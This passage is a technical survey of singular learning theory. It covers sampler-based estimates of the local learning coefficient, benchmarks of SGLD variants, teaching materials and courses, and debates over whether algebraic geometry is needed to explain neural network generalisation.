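Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran SGLD at one fixed setting (γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps) on their two-parameter polynomial networks and compared its estimates of λ with the exact values. SGLD underestimated λ whenever it returned a number, and it returned NaN for three of the largest configurations. For networks that square their inputs, the error grew from 9.7 per cent with one layer to 75.2 per cent with five.

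The chains were probably too short. The added noise moves each weight by only about 0.3 over 10,000 steps. In the five-layer network, the loss vanishes to order 62 at the origin, so it is almost zero throughout the region the chain can explore.

### Noise in the recorded losses

In the one-weight regression with n = 10,000 and batches of 500, the coefficient is 0.5, but the noise in a single recorded batch loss, multiplied by nβ, is about 34. Averaging over 1,000 steps reduces the noise to about 1.1. Computing the loss of w* on the same batches and averaging the differences would reduce it to about 0.05, because most of the noise is common to both losses.

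Noise affects the variance-based estimator more, because this estimator multiplies the noise variance by (nβ)². In the same example, using one batch per point would add about 1,200 to the estimate. With 64 batches per point, the noise term falls to about 18, and the subtraction in Cai's correction removes it on average. But with 1,000 independent points, the result would still vary by about 0.9 from run to run, which is more than the coefficient.

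Cai's proof that the correction is unbiased requires evaluation batches independent of those used to run the chain, so it does not cover the usual practice of reusing gradient batches to save computation. Replacing negative results with zero also reintroduces an upward bias. The dip and rebound that Cai found on MNIST appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and pull strength γ, so they do not depend on a single choice of γ.

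### What convergence theory says

Langevin samplers approximate a continuous random process that has the posterior as its stationary distribution under mild conditions. The samplers can fail because they take finite steps, and Hitchcock and Hoogland review several results showing this. In 1996 Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed that the finite-step sampler fails to converge for a class of polynomial log-densities with degenerate critical points. In 2011 Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved that it diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly far from the origin.

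A smaller step does not fix this, as the loss K = w⁴ shows. A gradient step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw², so it moves the weight further from zero whenever |w| exceeds 1/√(εnβ). For n = 10,000, this threshold is 3.0 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 30 at ε = 10⁻⁶. The added noise will eventually carry the chain past any such threshold, though almost certainly not within a real run.

Degeneracy at the minimum does not by itself cause the divergence. The function w⁴/(1 + w²) also has λ = 1/4, but its gradient grows only linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest working out which region a chain effectively explores, which could lead to guarantees for local sampling.

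### The 2025 benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland built deep linear networks with a known LLC for their benchmark. They started with simple weight matrices of zeros and ones, then applied random invertible changes of basis between the layers, which make the weights look realistic without changing the LLC. For each sampler, they ran one chain of 50,000 steps per network and discarded the first 90 per cent of the steps.

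One study compared plain SGLD, versions with RMSProp and Adam preconditioning, and two samplers that use momentum. At the most degenerate solutions of large networks, the two preconditioned versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its chains diverged.

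Another advantage of RMSProp is that its failures are easy to notice. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude more than d/2, which no true coefficient can exceed. Adam's estimates deteriorate more gradually. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of an attention head in a small language model, RMSProp gave consistent curves over training, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

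The ranking was different on networks small enough for the exact coefficient to be calculated at typical solutions. There the two momentum samplers did best overall, and both preconditioned samplers consistently overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. A known flaw may be responsible. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that preconditioned samplers are biased unless they include a computationally demanding correction term, which the benchmark's versions leave out. Without it, a preconditioner that takes smaller steps where gradients are large makes the chain spend more time in steep places, where the loss is higher. For a quadratic loss in one dimension, such a preconditioner would double the estimate if it adapted instantly.

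Many applications need only the order of the coefficients, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often the estimates put a pair of networks in the right order. The preconditioned samplers again did better on the larger networks, and they got the order right at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This supports using the estimates for relative comparisons, but the test was fairly easy because the networks differed in width and depth, so their true coefficients were often far apart. Two checkpoints of one network may differ by a few per cent. The estimates can also reverse the order. For two-layer polynomial networks, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found exact values of 3/16 (0.1875) for a cubic activation and 3/20 (0.15) for a quartic one, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093.

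### Details of the data that the chain cannot detect

Even with an accurate sampler, an LLC estimate can miss part of what a network has learned. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* treats the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a linear map and splits it into patterns of different strength, called modes. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution, the "effective true distribution". The paper proves that LLC estimates hardly depend on the weak modes, under assumptions about how little the network's gradients respond to those modes. In practice, the estimates therefore describe the geometry of the simplified distribution.

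A loss with two weights behaves similarly. Let K = ½w₁² + ½(0.01w₂)², so that λ = 1. With γ = 1, the estimate is 0.49 at nβ = 30, where w₂ contributes almost nothing, and 0.94 at nβ = 72,382. The paper describes the inverse temperature as a resolution dial. If a language model learns a rare pattern, such as a response to an unusual trigger phrase, its LLC curve at nβ = 30 may not change at all.

### Reading the number

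Even when λ̂ is a sound estimate, doubling it does not generally give the number of parameters in use. By the volume law, 2λ counts directions only where the loss rises quadratically in all of them. The doubled estimate would also change with γ or nβ.

Another common mistake is to read λ̂ as a measure of flatness in the Hessian's sense. Multiplying K by 100 makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian 100 times larger but leaves λ unchanged, because the factor affects only the constant in the volume law. The mistake is understandable, since a short chain or a strong pull makes λ̂ nearly proportional to curvature. If two checkpoints differ only in curvature, the gap between their estimates should shrink as nβ and the chain length grow, provided the step size stays small enough.

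λ̂ does not measure the simplicity of a function either, because the LLC belongs to a parameter. Two 2×2 matrices that multiply to zero always compute the zero function, yet their LLC can be 3/2 or 2. The definition of the local coefficient prevents this mistake, since it measures volume around particular weights.

The definition also requires those weights to be a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training often is not one. Cai therefore calls the value at such a checkpoint a finite-scale response rather than an estimate of the LLC. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* partly defends using such checkpoints by suggesting that the weights may be close to a minimum for the simplified distribution even if they are not one for the full data. That could explain why estimates at checkpoints are often stable, but users would still need to show that it holds for their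 network.

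## How is the material taught to machine learning researchers?

Most introductions to singular learning theory written for machine learning researchers since 2023 reverse the order of Watanabe's proofs. They start from a volume or a free energy, which a reader can follow with calculus, and treat the geometry briefly. Readers therefore reach the definition of λ much sooner. But few of these introductions teach the conditions under which the free-energy theorem holds, or how to tell a good estimate of λ from a bad one.

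### Watanabe's two books

Students call *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) the grey book, after its cover. *Learn about SLT*, a reading guide from Timaeus, describes it chapter by chapter. Chapter 1 sketches the ideas of the proofs, and chapters 2 to 5 briefly introduce algebraic geometry, manifolds, Schwartz distributions and empirical processes. Chapter 6 contains the main proofs, and chapter 7 covers applications. The guide warns that this is "not an easy book to read". Someone who finishes it can compute a coefficient from a resolution and state the conditions of the theorem, but most readers without graduate mathematics will need other textbooks for the background chapters.

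*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), the green book, is easier to learn from. Watanabe treats regular models first, then models in which K is already a product of powers, and only then the general case, so a reader can work out the free energy of a singular model before learning about resolution of singularities. Each chapter ends with exercises, and the book covers true distributions outside the model, which require relatively finite variance. Watanabe gives most of the proofs but takes some technical results from the grey book. His explanation of WAIC and WBIC is good preparation for judging an estimate of λ, although the book is five years older than the estimator for trained networks. Timaeus's guide also lists Joe Suzuki's *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan*, an exercise book for people who prefer to learn with statistical software.

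### The Melbourne seminar and the first introductions

Much of the introductory material in English originated with the group around Daniel Murfet in Melbourne. The group runs a weekly seminar at metauni, a community that meets on the online game platform Roblox, and dozens of the seminar's sessions have been about singular learning theory.

Liam Carroll wrote his master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2021), under Murfet's supervision. *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a page on Carroll's website, summarises it. He sampled the posteriors of small two-layer ReLU networks and found phase transitions when he varied the true distribution. Chen and colleagues later looked for such transitions by varying the sample size. Two more master's theses followed in 2022: Spencer Wong's *From Analytic to Algebraic*, on the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks, and Matt Farrugia-Roberts's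 *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, on their degenerate parameters. The theses suit a student who knows the definitions and wants a long worked study of one kind of network, but they are less suitable as a first course.

In his January 2023 introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland credits Carroll's thesis and the metauni notes as sources. He starts with BIC, explains why symmetries of the weights invalidate it, and rewrites the posterior in the language of physics. He introduces λ only when he reaches the free-energy formula, where he describes it as a measure of how bad a singularity is and includes a picture of a resolution. The introduction explains what λ does but not how to calculate it.

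Hoogland mentions compactness, independence and realizability, and he ends with a list of objections. He thinks it unimportant that ReLU networks are not analytic. His biggest doubt is about the link between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. One of his main claims, that more complex singularities make for simpler functions, is too strong. In the example from Lau and colleagues, the random lookup table has the smaller λ.

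*Singular Learning Theory for Dummies* retells Hoogland's post and grades the mathematics of each section. Grade I is trivial, grade II takes effort, and grade III is material the author accepts without following. The grades are useful because readers can see which steps they are taking on trust.

### Carroll's sequence and the 2023 summit

Carroll turned his thesis into five posts, which he published between 16 and 24 June 2023. In the first, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, he says that readers need a basic grasp of Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but no algebraic geometry. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* defines λ as the exponent of the volume of nearly true parameters. The third post covers the free-energy formula. The fourth classifies the ways a two-layer ReLU network can change its weights without changing its function,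 and the fifth uses that classification to explain the phase transitions from the thesis.

After the second post, a reader should be able to compute λ for a function such as a²b² by integrating. The sequence can still mislead a beginner in two ways. Carroll uses "WBIC" for a simplified version of the free-energy formula, but Watanabe uses the term for something else. The main examples are ReLU networks, for which the free-energy theorem has no general proof.

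One reader objected in the comments to the contrast between a classical theory that counts parameters and a singular theory that does not. VC theory, a central part of classical learning theory, bases its measure of complexity on how many different behaviours a class of models can produce, and that measure need not equal the number of parameters. The reader added that VC theory also fails to explain why neural networks generalise. The objection is fair, because the contrast holds for Bayesian model comparison, where BIC counts parameters, but not for all earlier theory.

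Carroll wrote the sequence to accompany the June 2023 summit, which produced more than 20 hours of recorded lectures. Lin announced that the first week, the Primer, would introduce the foundations of the theory and the related statistical physics, then outline a research agenda for alignment. Registration was free. The recordings later became hard to find. One reader reported that the link to the video channel was dead, and Carroll replied that the playlist organising the lectures had "splintered".

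### A dialogue and a set of slides

Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024) is for people who will not watch a dozen hours of lectures. In it, Alice asks questions and Bob answers them. Bob first shows her a posterior that jumps from one region to another as data accumulate. He then explains the jump by how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks.

Alice works out the regular case herself and gets the exponent d/2. She assumes that vanishing second derivatives are too unlikely to matter, and Bob tells her that this is completely wrong for neural networks.

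Bob never calculates the exponent of a singular example, and he gives no conditions for the theorem. At the end of the dialogue, Alice asks what the learning coefficient means away from a local optimum, how to interpret a change in it during training, and how much computation it takes. Bob leaves without answering, although these are the questions that someone about to use the estimator most needs answered.

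At the other extreme, Pepin Lehalleur's slides of April 2024 start with the geometry but avoid resolutions until the reader has seen two examples, a sum of squares and a product of powers. For each example he finds λ in three ways, from a volume, from the poles of the zeta function and from the integral of e^(−nK), leaving some calculations as exercises. He then introduces Hironaka's theorem, followed by Bayesian statistics, Watanabe's results, WBIC and the local estimator. A student who works through the slides sees λ defined by volume, free energy, resolution and sampling, and can check that the definitions agree.

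The slides state the main conditions for realizable models and name relatively finite variance without explaining it. Besides the example with the wrong multiplicity, a second example contains a slip. When K rises quadratically in every direction away from a smooth optimal set, Pepin Lehalleur gives λ as half the dimension of that set, but it should be half the number of remaining directions. For K = w₁² with three parameters, his formula gives 1, but the correct value is 1/2.

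His advice on the estimator also understates the effect of γ, the strength of the pull. A strong pull can nearly halve the estimate even in the one-weight model, yet he writes that γ matters for numerical stability but does not affect the results too much.

### Timaeus's two paths

Timaeus's guide recommends that everyone read Järviniemi's dialogue first and then choose a path. The theoretical path is for people with a background in mathematics (especially algebraic geometry), physics or statistical learning theory. Its essential reading is Carroll's sequence and a set of pen-and-paper exercises, with Watanabe's 2022 survey and his two books coming later. But Carroll's sequence requires only calculus and basic Bayesian statistics, so a machine learning researcher who takes the stated background literally might skip material they could easily follow.

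A good exercise at this level uses a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μ³. If the true μ is 0, then K = ½μ⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the true μ is 0.1, K is quadratic near its minimum and λ = 1/2. But with n = 10,000 observations, the interval where K is at most 1/n has a width of about 0.48 in both cases. The difference in λ begins to affect the width noticeably only when n is well above two million. The calculation shows students that a coefficient can be correct and still give little information about the available data.

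The applied path, for people with a background in machine learning, starts with the paper by Lau and colleagues and a shorter explanation of it, then Furman and Lau's test on deep linear networks. Learners then work through example notebooks, read summaries of papers on developmental interpretability and start estimating the local learning coefficient of their own models.

This path gives the most practice with estimates but does not require learners to calculate a coefficient by hand. They can fill that gap by running a notebook on a deep linear network and comparing the result with Aoyagi's formula. The guide's reading list stops in 2024, so it omits the 2025 benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland and version 2.0 of DevInterp.

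### Courses and mentored programmes

The most intensive taught course is the Iliad Intensive, run by Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It first ran in London in April 2026. According to Iliad, the course lasts four weeks, with five days a week and one module of about 6.5 hours each day. Singular learning theory is one of the 20 modules, so it gets about 6.5 of the 130 hours. A day can include lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding. Iliad promises "more math and less coding" than ARENA, a programme in alignment engineering.

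Iliad has released the teaching materials. The module on singular learning theory describes degeneracy through the Fisher matrix, the curvature of the loss and the map from parameters to functions. It then defines the LLC by volume and finishes with Watanabe's free-energy formula. The published outline does not mention resolutions or sampling. The next two days cover training dynamics and data attribution, the study of how individual training examples affect a model. Degeneracy comes up again in data attribution because the classical method assumes a unique minimum.

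The prerequisites for the whole course are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science. Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants in April. It told one prospective applicant that courses in calculus and probability, plus self-study of linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough for the April cohort. For the courses from August to November 2026, Iliad selected applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". It also runs a three-month fellowship in which participants do research with a mentor.

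Mentored programmes assume less knowledge of the theory. Murfet and Hoogland mentor students in MATS, the programme in which Hoogland wrote his 2023 introduction. In the description of their stream, *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, they ask for a strong background in mathematics, physics, computer science or biology, and a willingness to run experiments. They do not expect deep expertise in singular learning theory but write that "a shallow familiarity will help". Possible projects range from experiments on making models forget information to proofs about the convergence of samplers.

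LOGML, a summer school on geometry and machine learning, has also offered projects on the subject. Li proposed *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*, a project about the LLC. In *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, Estan Ruiz plans to teach some of the theory and then let the group choose an application. One suggested application is to fine-tune language models with different safety techniques and track how the LLC changes. The description of this project gives no hours or prerequisites.

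University courses cover the theory in less depth, if at all. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety has three hours of lectures a week from September to December 2026. It has no formal prerequisites, and students are assessed on a research project. The suggested readings include the Iliad curriculum. One week covers Bayesian learning, gradient descent and phase transitions, but singular learning theory is not on the list of topics.

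Levine wrote his September 2026 invitation for working mathematicians who have never studied AI safety. He introduces λ through volume, with w² and a²b² as examples, then states Watanabe's theorem with its conditions and outlines resolution of singularities and sampling. He assumes that the model can reproduce the true distribution. This already implies relatively finite variance, so the reader does not learn when that condition can fail.

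Levine then turns directly to open problems. One concerns a network with a single hidden layer that adds two numbers modulo p. Some of its exact solutions are easy to interpret because each hidden neuron uses waves of a single frequency. Levine asks whether, near such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest LLC has this form. The first interesting case, p = 5 with nine hidden neurons, already has 135 parameters. This is much harder than computing an area on a square, and Levine suggests using symmetry or computer algebra. For training, he recommends the Iliad Intensive, MATS and SPAR, another mentoring programme.

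### What a student can do afterwards

Three abilities are useful to compare: computing one coefficient by hand, stating the conditions of the free-energy theorem, and judging an estimate from a trained network.

| Material | How it introduces λ | Compute one by hand? | State the conditions? | Judge an estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe's 2009 book | Resolution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watanabe's 2018 book | Free energy, then resolution | Yes | Yes, including unrealizable models | Partly, through WBIC |
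| Hoogland's introduction | Free energy | No | Some of them | No |
| Carroll's sequence | Volume | Simple cases | Some of them | No |
| Järviniemi's dialogue | Volume | Regular case only | No | No |
| Pepin Lehalleur's slides | Volume, zeta function and free energy, then resolution and sampling | Yes | Yes, for realizable models | Formula only |
| Timaeus's applied path | Volume and sampling | Not required | Only from the papers | Yes, with practice |
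| Iliad's module | Volume, then free energy | Simple cases | Not in the outline | Not in the outline |
| Levine's invitation | Volume, then free energy | Simple cases | Yes, for realizable models | No |

No single item covers all three well. The volume definition is the quickest way to a first calculation, but it leaves out the random part of the likelihood, which is where most of the conditions come from. A learner who starts with the estimator gets numbers immediately but has no independent value to compare them with.

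The summit lectures and the metauni seminar are harder to place in the table, because what viewers learn depends on which talks they watch. The summit took place about two months before Lau and colleagues released their estimator, so newcomers who want to use it also need later material.

### Is there evidence that the teaching works?

There appear to be no published completion rates, tests of understanding or counts of graduates' papers for any of these courses or reading paths. Iliad comes closest, reporting that participants in April 2026 generally liked the course and would recommend it, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. This feedback covers the whole month, so it does not show what anyone learned on the day devoted to singular learning theory.

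A few careers show that people can move from a thesis or a training programme into research on the theory. Timaeus listed Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts among its collaborators when it launched, and both later co-wrote a paper with Hoogland and Murfet on how language models develop during training. Hoogland went from student to mentor at MATS. This anecdotal evidence is little help in judging the written materials, because a master's student has a supervisor and nobody has counted the readers who gave up.

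The missing evidence would be easy to collect. Instructors could test students before and after the module on finding λ for a simple function, explaining why a given network falls outside the theorem, and spotting a sampling chain that has not converged. They could then follow the same students for a year to see whether those skills help them do research.

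## Does productive research need the algebraic geometry?

Researchers use algebraic geometry to compute exact learning coefficients and to prove new theorems about them. They have rarely needed it to measure trained networks, which is mainly what alignment researchers use the theory for. People who argue about whether the geometry is necessary often mix up these two kinds of work. They also disagree about whether the theory explains anything about neural networks at all, which is a separate question.

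Watanabe takes the strongest position, concluding that nobody can understand deep learning without algebraic geometry. He argues that the smaller models inside a deep network correspond to algebraic varieties (sets defined by polynomial equations) in parameter space. Two numbers, λ and the singular fluctuation ν, describe how Bayesian learning behaves, and he defines both through a resolution of singularities.

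His proofs depend on the geometry, but people can use a theorem without being able to repeat its proof, as most users of the central limit theorem do. And his argument concerns the Bayesian posterior, so it can't show that the geometry is necessary for understanding gradient descent.

### Counting weights on a grid

Erdil (2023), in *My impression of singular learning theory*, tried to do without the geometry. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has finitely many parameter settings. Erdil defines a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of the share of settings that compute it. If training samples settings with a probability that depends only on their loss, it will tend to find functions that many settings compute. He expects these functions to be simple, because a simple function needs only some of the bits in the weights and the rest can take any value. A commenter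 added that this idea goes back to the 1990s and requires no algebraic geometry. Erdil agreed that the idea was not new and asked what the singular theory adds.

The network y = abx shows how the counting works. Let a and b run over a fine grid from −1 to 1, and treat two functions as the same if their products ab round to the same multiple of 0.01. About 3.1 per cent of the settings compute the zero function, and 0.35 per cent compute y = 0.5x. The zero function is therefore about nine times as common, and a single integral is enough to calculate both percentages.

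Another commenter replied that Erdil's count is essentially the volume definition of λ, which needs only calculus, and that resolution of singularities is needed only to compute its value. The commenter also asked how anyone would calculate Erdil's complexity in practice, since it depends on how the rounding is done. In the example, rounding to multiples of 0.0001 raises the ratio from 9 to 16. The volume law describes how such counts change as the rounding becomes finer.

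Another objection was that the count cannot distinguish parameters that compute the same function. Both (0, 0) and (0, 1) give y = 0, but only (0, 0) is a crossing point. Erdil asked why anyone interested in generalisation would need to know which one training finds. The reply was that training stops near a solution, not exactly on it. If each weight is too large by 0.01, the network near (0, 0) computes y = 0.0001x, while the network near (0, 1) computes about y = 0.01x and has a squared error about 10,000 times as large.

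Erdil also objected to the assumption of analyticity, and this point is harder to answer. Two functions can be almost equal everywhere and still have different learning coefficients. For example, w⁴ and w⁴ + 10⁻⁸w² differ by at most 10⁻⁸ between −1 and 1, but the first has λ = 1/4 and the second has λ = 1/2. Their low-loss regions differ noticeably only at tolerances of around 10⁻¹⁶ or less, which are too small for any data set to resolve.

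Vaintrob makes a related criticism in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's formula is correct in the limit, but the limit requires an exact singularity, and in a network with many parameters the error at realistic sample sizes could be enormous. Vaintrob thinks the theory's predictions for estimates of λ are already wrong by more than a constant factor. If so, even a correct exact coefficient may differ from the value a practitioner measures. This weakens the case for computing exact coefficients of large networks, even where this is possible.

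### Does a small coefficient explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that Watanabe's theorems cannot identify what makes neural networks generalise well, because the theorems apply to any model that meets their conditions. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and do well on new ones, but a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points would probably do very badly. An explanation must therefore identify something neural networks have that such polynomials lack. Skalse adds that classical learning theory already explains why models generalise when data are unlimited.

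His example is a polynomial with redundant parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. The constant function f = 1 fits, and so does f = x⁴. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the smallest coefficient, because the weights around it can move in many directions without changing the function. If so, the theory would favour a complicated function over a simple one. Murfet replied that he was not sure which function had the smaller coefficient, and the discussion moved on without anyone calculating it.

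We can answer the question with the rules for sums and products. If the inputs take at least five different values, K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the polynomial's five coefficients. Each of the five terms contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴. The multiplicity is 11 for f = 1 and 7 for f = x⁴, so the log log n term favours the constant. With only the single observation, λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit, because θ₁ enters the prediction linearly.

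The constant function also has the larger volume at a fixed tolerance. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, the prior probability that all five coefficients lie within 0.1 of those of f = 1 is about 17 times the corresponding probability for x⁴. So this model is biased towards the simpler function, contrary to Skalse's claim. Finding the mistake requires being able to compute a coefficient, but not resolution of singularities.

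His general objection still holds, because in the w⁸ model of Lau and colleagues a random lookup table has a smaller λ than the identity. Murfet accepted that such models exist, but answered that λ measures how much it takes to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program.

Murfet then distinguished explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, despite BIC, from explaining why neural networks in particular do so. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining the first, apart from open questions about finite data, gradient descent and relatively finite variance. It doesn't explain the second, and only reduces it to the question of why networks trained on natural data have a low best loss, a low λ and a low ν. Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better. He would rather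 study the map from parameters to functions directly, since he believes it gives simple functions exponentially more parameter settings.

Carroll defended his introductory posts by pointing out that they claim only that singular models can generalise well. He considers the polynomial example pathological and expects λ to correlate with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. In his own experiments, for instance, the posterior gave more weight to a solution with one active hidden unit than to a solution with two. Skalse agreed that the correlation is likely in neural networks, but insisted that it does not follow from the theorems and has to be assumed.

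Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. He is right that λ, by definition, depends on both, as well as on the true distribution. The λ/n formula is also a statement about generalisation. But knowing this is not enough to work out the value of λ for a transformer's map, so Skalse's question about neural networks remains open. Murfet wrote that he now sees the theory's value in explaining phase transitions and emergent structure, and that this might eventually help with generalisation.

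### What recent papers use

Murfet said in a 2024 interview with Filan that, for years, much of the theoretical work consisted of one PhD student computing λ for one model, which took "some hardcore algebraic geometry". Research on exact values of λ still depends on geometry, although an algorithm by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues now automates the geometry for two parameters. At the other extreme, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared geometric measurements with a known mechanism in a language model. Troiani and Murfet combined Watanabe's theorem with the theory of computation.

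| Work | What it produced | Main mathematics | Role of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues | Exact λ for two-parameter polynomials | Newton polygons | The algorithm replaces it |
| *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* | Guarantees for finite samples | Probability, changes of variables | Helps to verify the conditions |
| Troiani and Murfet | A bound on code length | Computability, partitions of parameter space | Only inside Watanabe's theorem |
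| Hitchcock and Hoogland | A benchmark for samplers | Linear algebra, Markov chains | Only behind the reference values |
| Cai | A correction for batch noise | Variance identities | None |
| Ji and colleagues | A comparison with a known circuit | Taylor expansions, linear algebra | None |

People who design estimators mostly use probability and statistical physics. For example, Cai's correction for batch noise is a standard technique from the analysis of variance.

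Some knowledge of the volume law still helps when testing estimators of λ. Cai's two test functions, u² and u²v², both have λ = 1/2, but the second has multiplicity 2, which lowers the value a perfect estimator should return at finite temperature. If u and v are uniform between −1 and 1 and nβ = 10,000, the variance formula gives about 0.40 for u²v² even without noise, and someone who knew only that λ = 1/2 would blame the estimator for the difference.

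### Stages in small transformers

In the interview, Murfet described one of the best-known measurements. He and his colleagues, including Hoogland, trained language models with about three million parameters and estimated the LLC throughout training. The estimates divided training into four or five stages in which the models learned qualitatively different things, and most of these stages were hard to see in the loss curve. Preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, which is about fifty times larger, looked similar.

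Murfet attributes the smooth loss curve to a large model learning many things at once. While one structure is stuck at a plateau, another part of the model may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents. This is one reason to estimate the refined LLCs of single attention heads. Murfet trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute values, and said that nobody knows how accurate those values are in language models.

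*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and others, 2025) describes stages of training and also tests an explanation for them. Each input sequence contains examples of a linear function, and the transformer has to infer the function from them. When the training set contains an intermediate number of different functions, the transformer first learns something like ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear function. Later it stops using this method and specialises in the functions in the training set.

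The proposed explanation is the trade-off in the free-energy formula. The general solution has a smaller λ but a higher loss on the training distribution, so training should favour it early and the alternative later. LLC estimates supported this account. The argument uses Watanabe's formula but replaces the number of observations with training time. That substitution is the weak step, and more geometry would not justify it. Nobody had to resolve a singularity to make or test the prediction.

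### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues wanted to know whether components that matter more to a computation are also more tightly constrained. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets, a task with a known algorithm. The model has one billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. Its 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the feedforward blocks that follow attention. With four types of bracket, the final model ranks the correct closing bracket first 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal continuations too.

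They first identified the mechanism without using geometry. They removed components one at a time, traced how information flowed between them, and assigned 26 components to a five-stage circuit. The stages encode each bracket, update a stack of open brackets, read the required type, turn it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To check this account, they deleted the 24 dimensions that appeared to hold the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

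To study the geometry, Ji and colleagues moved the weights of one component at a time and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed predictions. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this divergence, even in the middle of training. They also required the changed model to keep nearly the same predictions and accuracy. SGLD chains failed this requirement because they moved each weight by several times its typical size, even under standard settings. Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random displacements and discarded those that failed the requirement.

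They compared the geometry with the effect of removing each component:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Estimated LLC and removal effect at the final checkpoint | 0.64 |
| Changes in total curvature and in the component's own removal effect | 0.51 |
| Changes in total curvature and in the median removal effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Changes in the count of constrained directions and in the component's own removal effect | 0.40 |
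| Changes in that count and in the median removal effect of all components | 0.13 |

Total curvature is the trace of the component's Fisher matrix. All rows except the first give medians over the components, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The curvature result replicated on an independent set of strings. But a component's curvature followed the model-wide trend almost as closely as it followed the component's own effect, so it is weak evidence of when that component acquired its role.

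The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but its correlation with removal effects was only 0.09 for components inside the circuit, where it would have been most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. This adds no new constrained directions, so the count does not increase.

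Another measure, the curvature in the direction that scales a component's output up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with removal effects. This result is less impressive than it looks, because removing a component is the extreme case of scaling its output down. The measure is useful for finding important components, but it isn't a learning coefficient.

The results in this paper did not depend on resolution of singularities. For the smallest displacements, the quadratic approximation matched the average divergence to within 0.04 per cent. At a colder temperature, the first correction beyond curvature was typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate. The estimate also never settled on a value of λ. It grew about sixteenfold as the temperature parameter rose a hundredfold, from 10⁴ to 10⁶, because the Fisher matrix has no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues. These results are consistent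 with Watanabe's theory, but a researcher could have obtained them with linear algebra alone.

Local curvature did miss one development, which was the model learning to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The SGLD estimates changed with it (a correlation of 0.46), but none of the local measures did. These long-range estimates therefore contain some information about learning, even though they don't measure the LLC as defined.

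Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task. When they repeated the final-checkpoint comparison on brackets in natural text, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16. They had not identified the circuit on such text, so the drop could reflect a different mechanism. Either way, these measurements are not yet reliable enough to find unknown mechanisms without checking them by intervention.

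### From program lengths to an integral

Troiani and Murfet used Watanabe's theorem to connect λ with program length, the kind of complexity Skalse had in mind. In the Solomonoff distribution, each program of ℓ bits adds 2^(−ℓ) to the probability of the string it produces. That probability is a sum over discrete programs, while Zₙ is an integral over continuous parameters. Troiani and Murfet needed one fixed program whose output probabilities match Zₙ for data of any length.

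Their program starts with the whole parameter region, then repeatedly cuts the current cell into smaller ones and picks one with probability given by the prior. It generates each observation from the parameter at the centre of the current cell. Before observation t, it makes the cell small enough that using the centre changes the observation's log-probability by at most 1/t². Over all t, these changes add up to at most π²/6, which gives the factor of e^(π²/6) ≈ 5.2 in their result.

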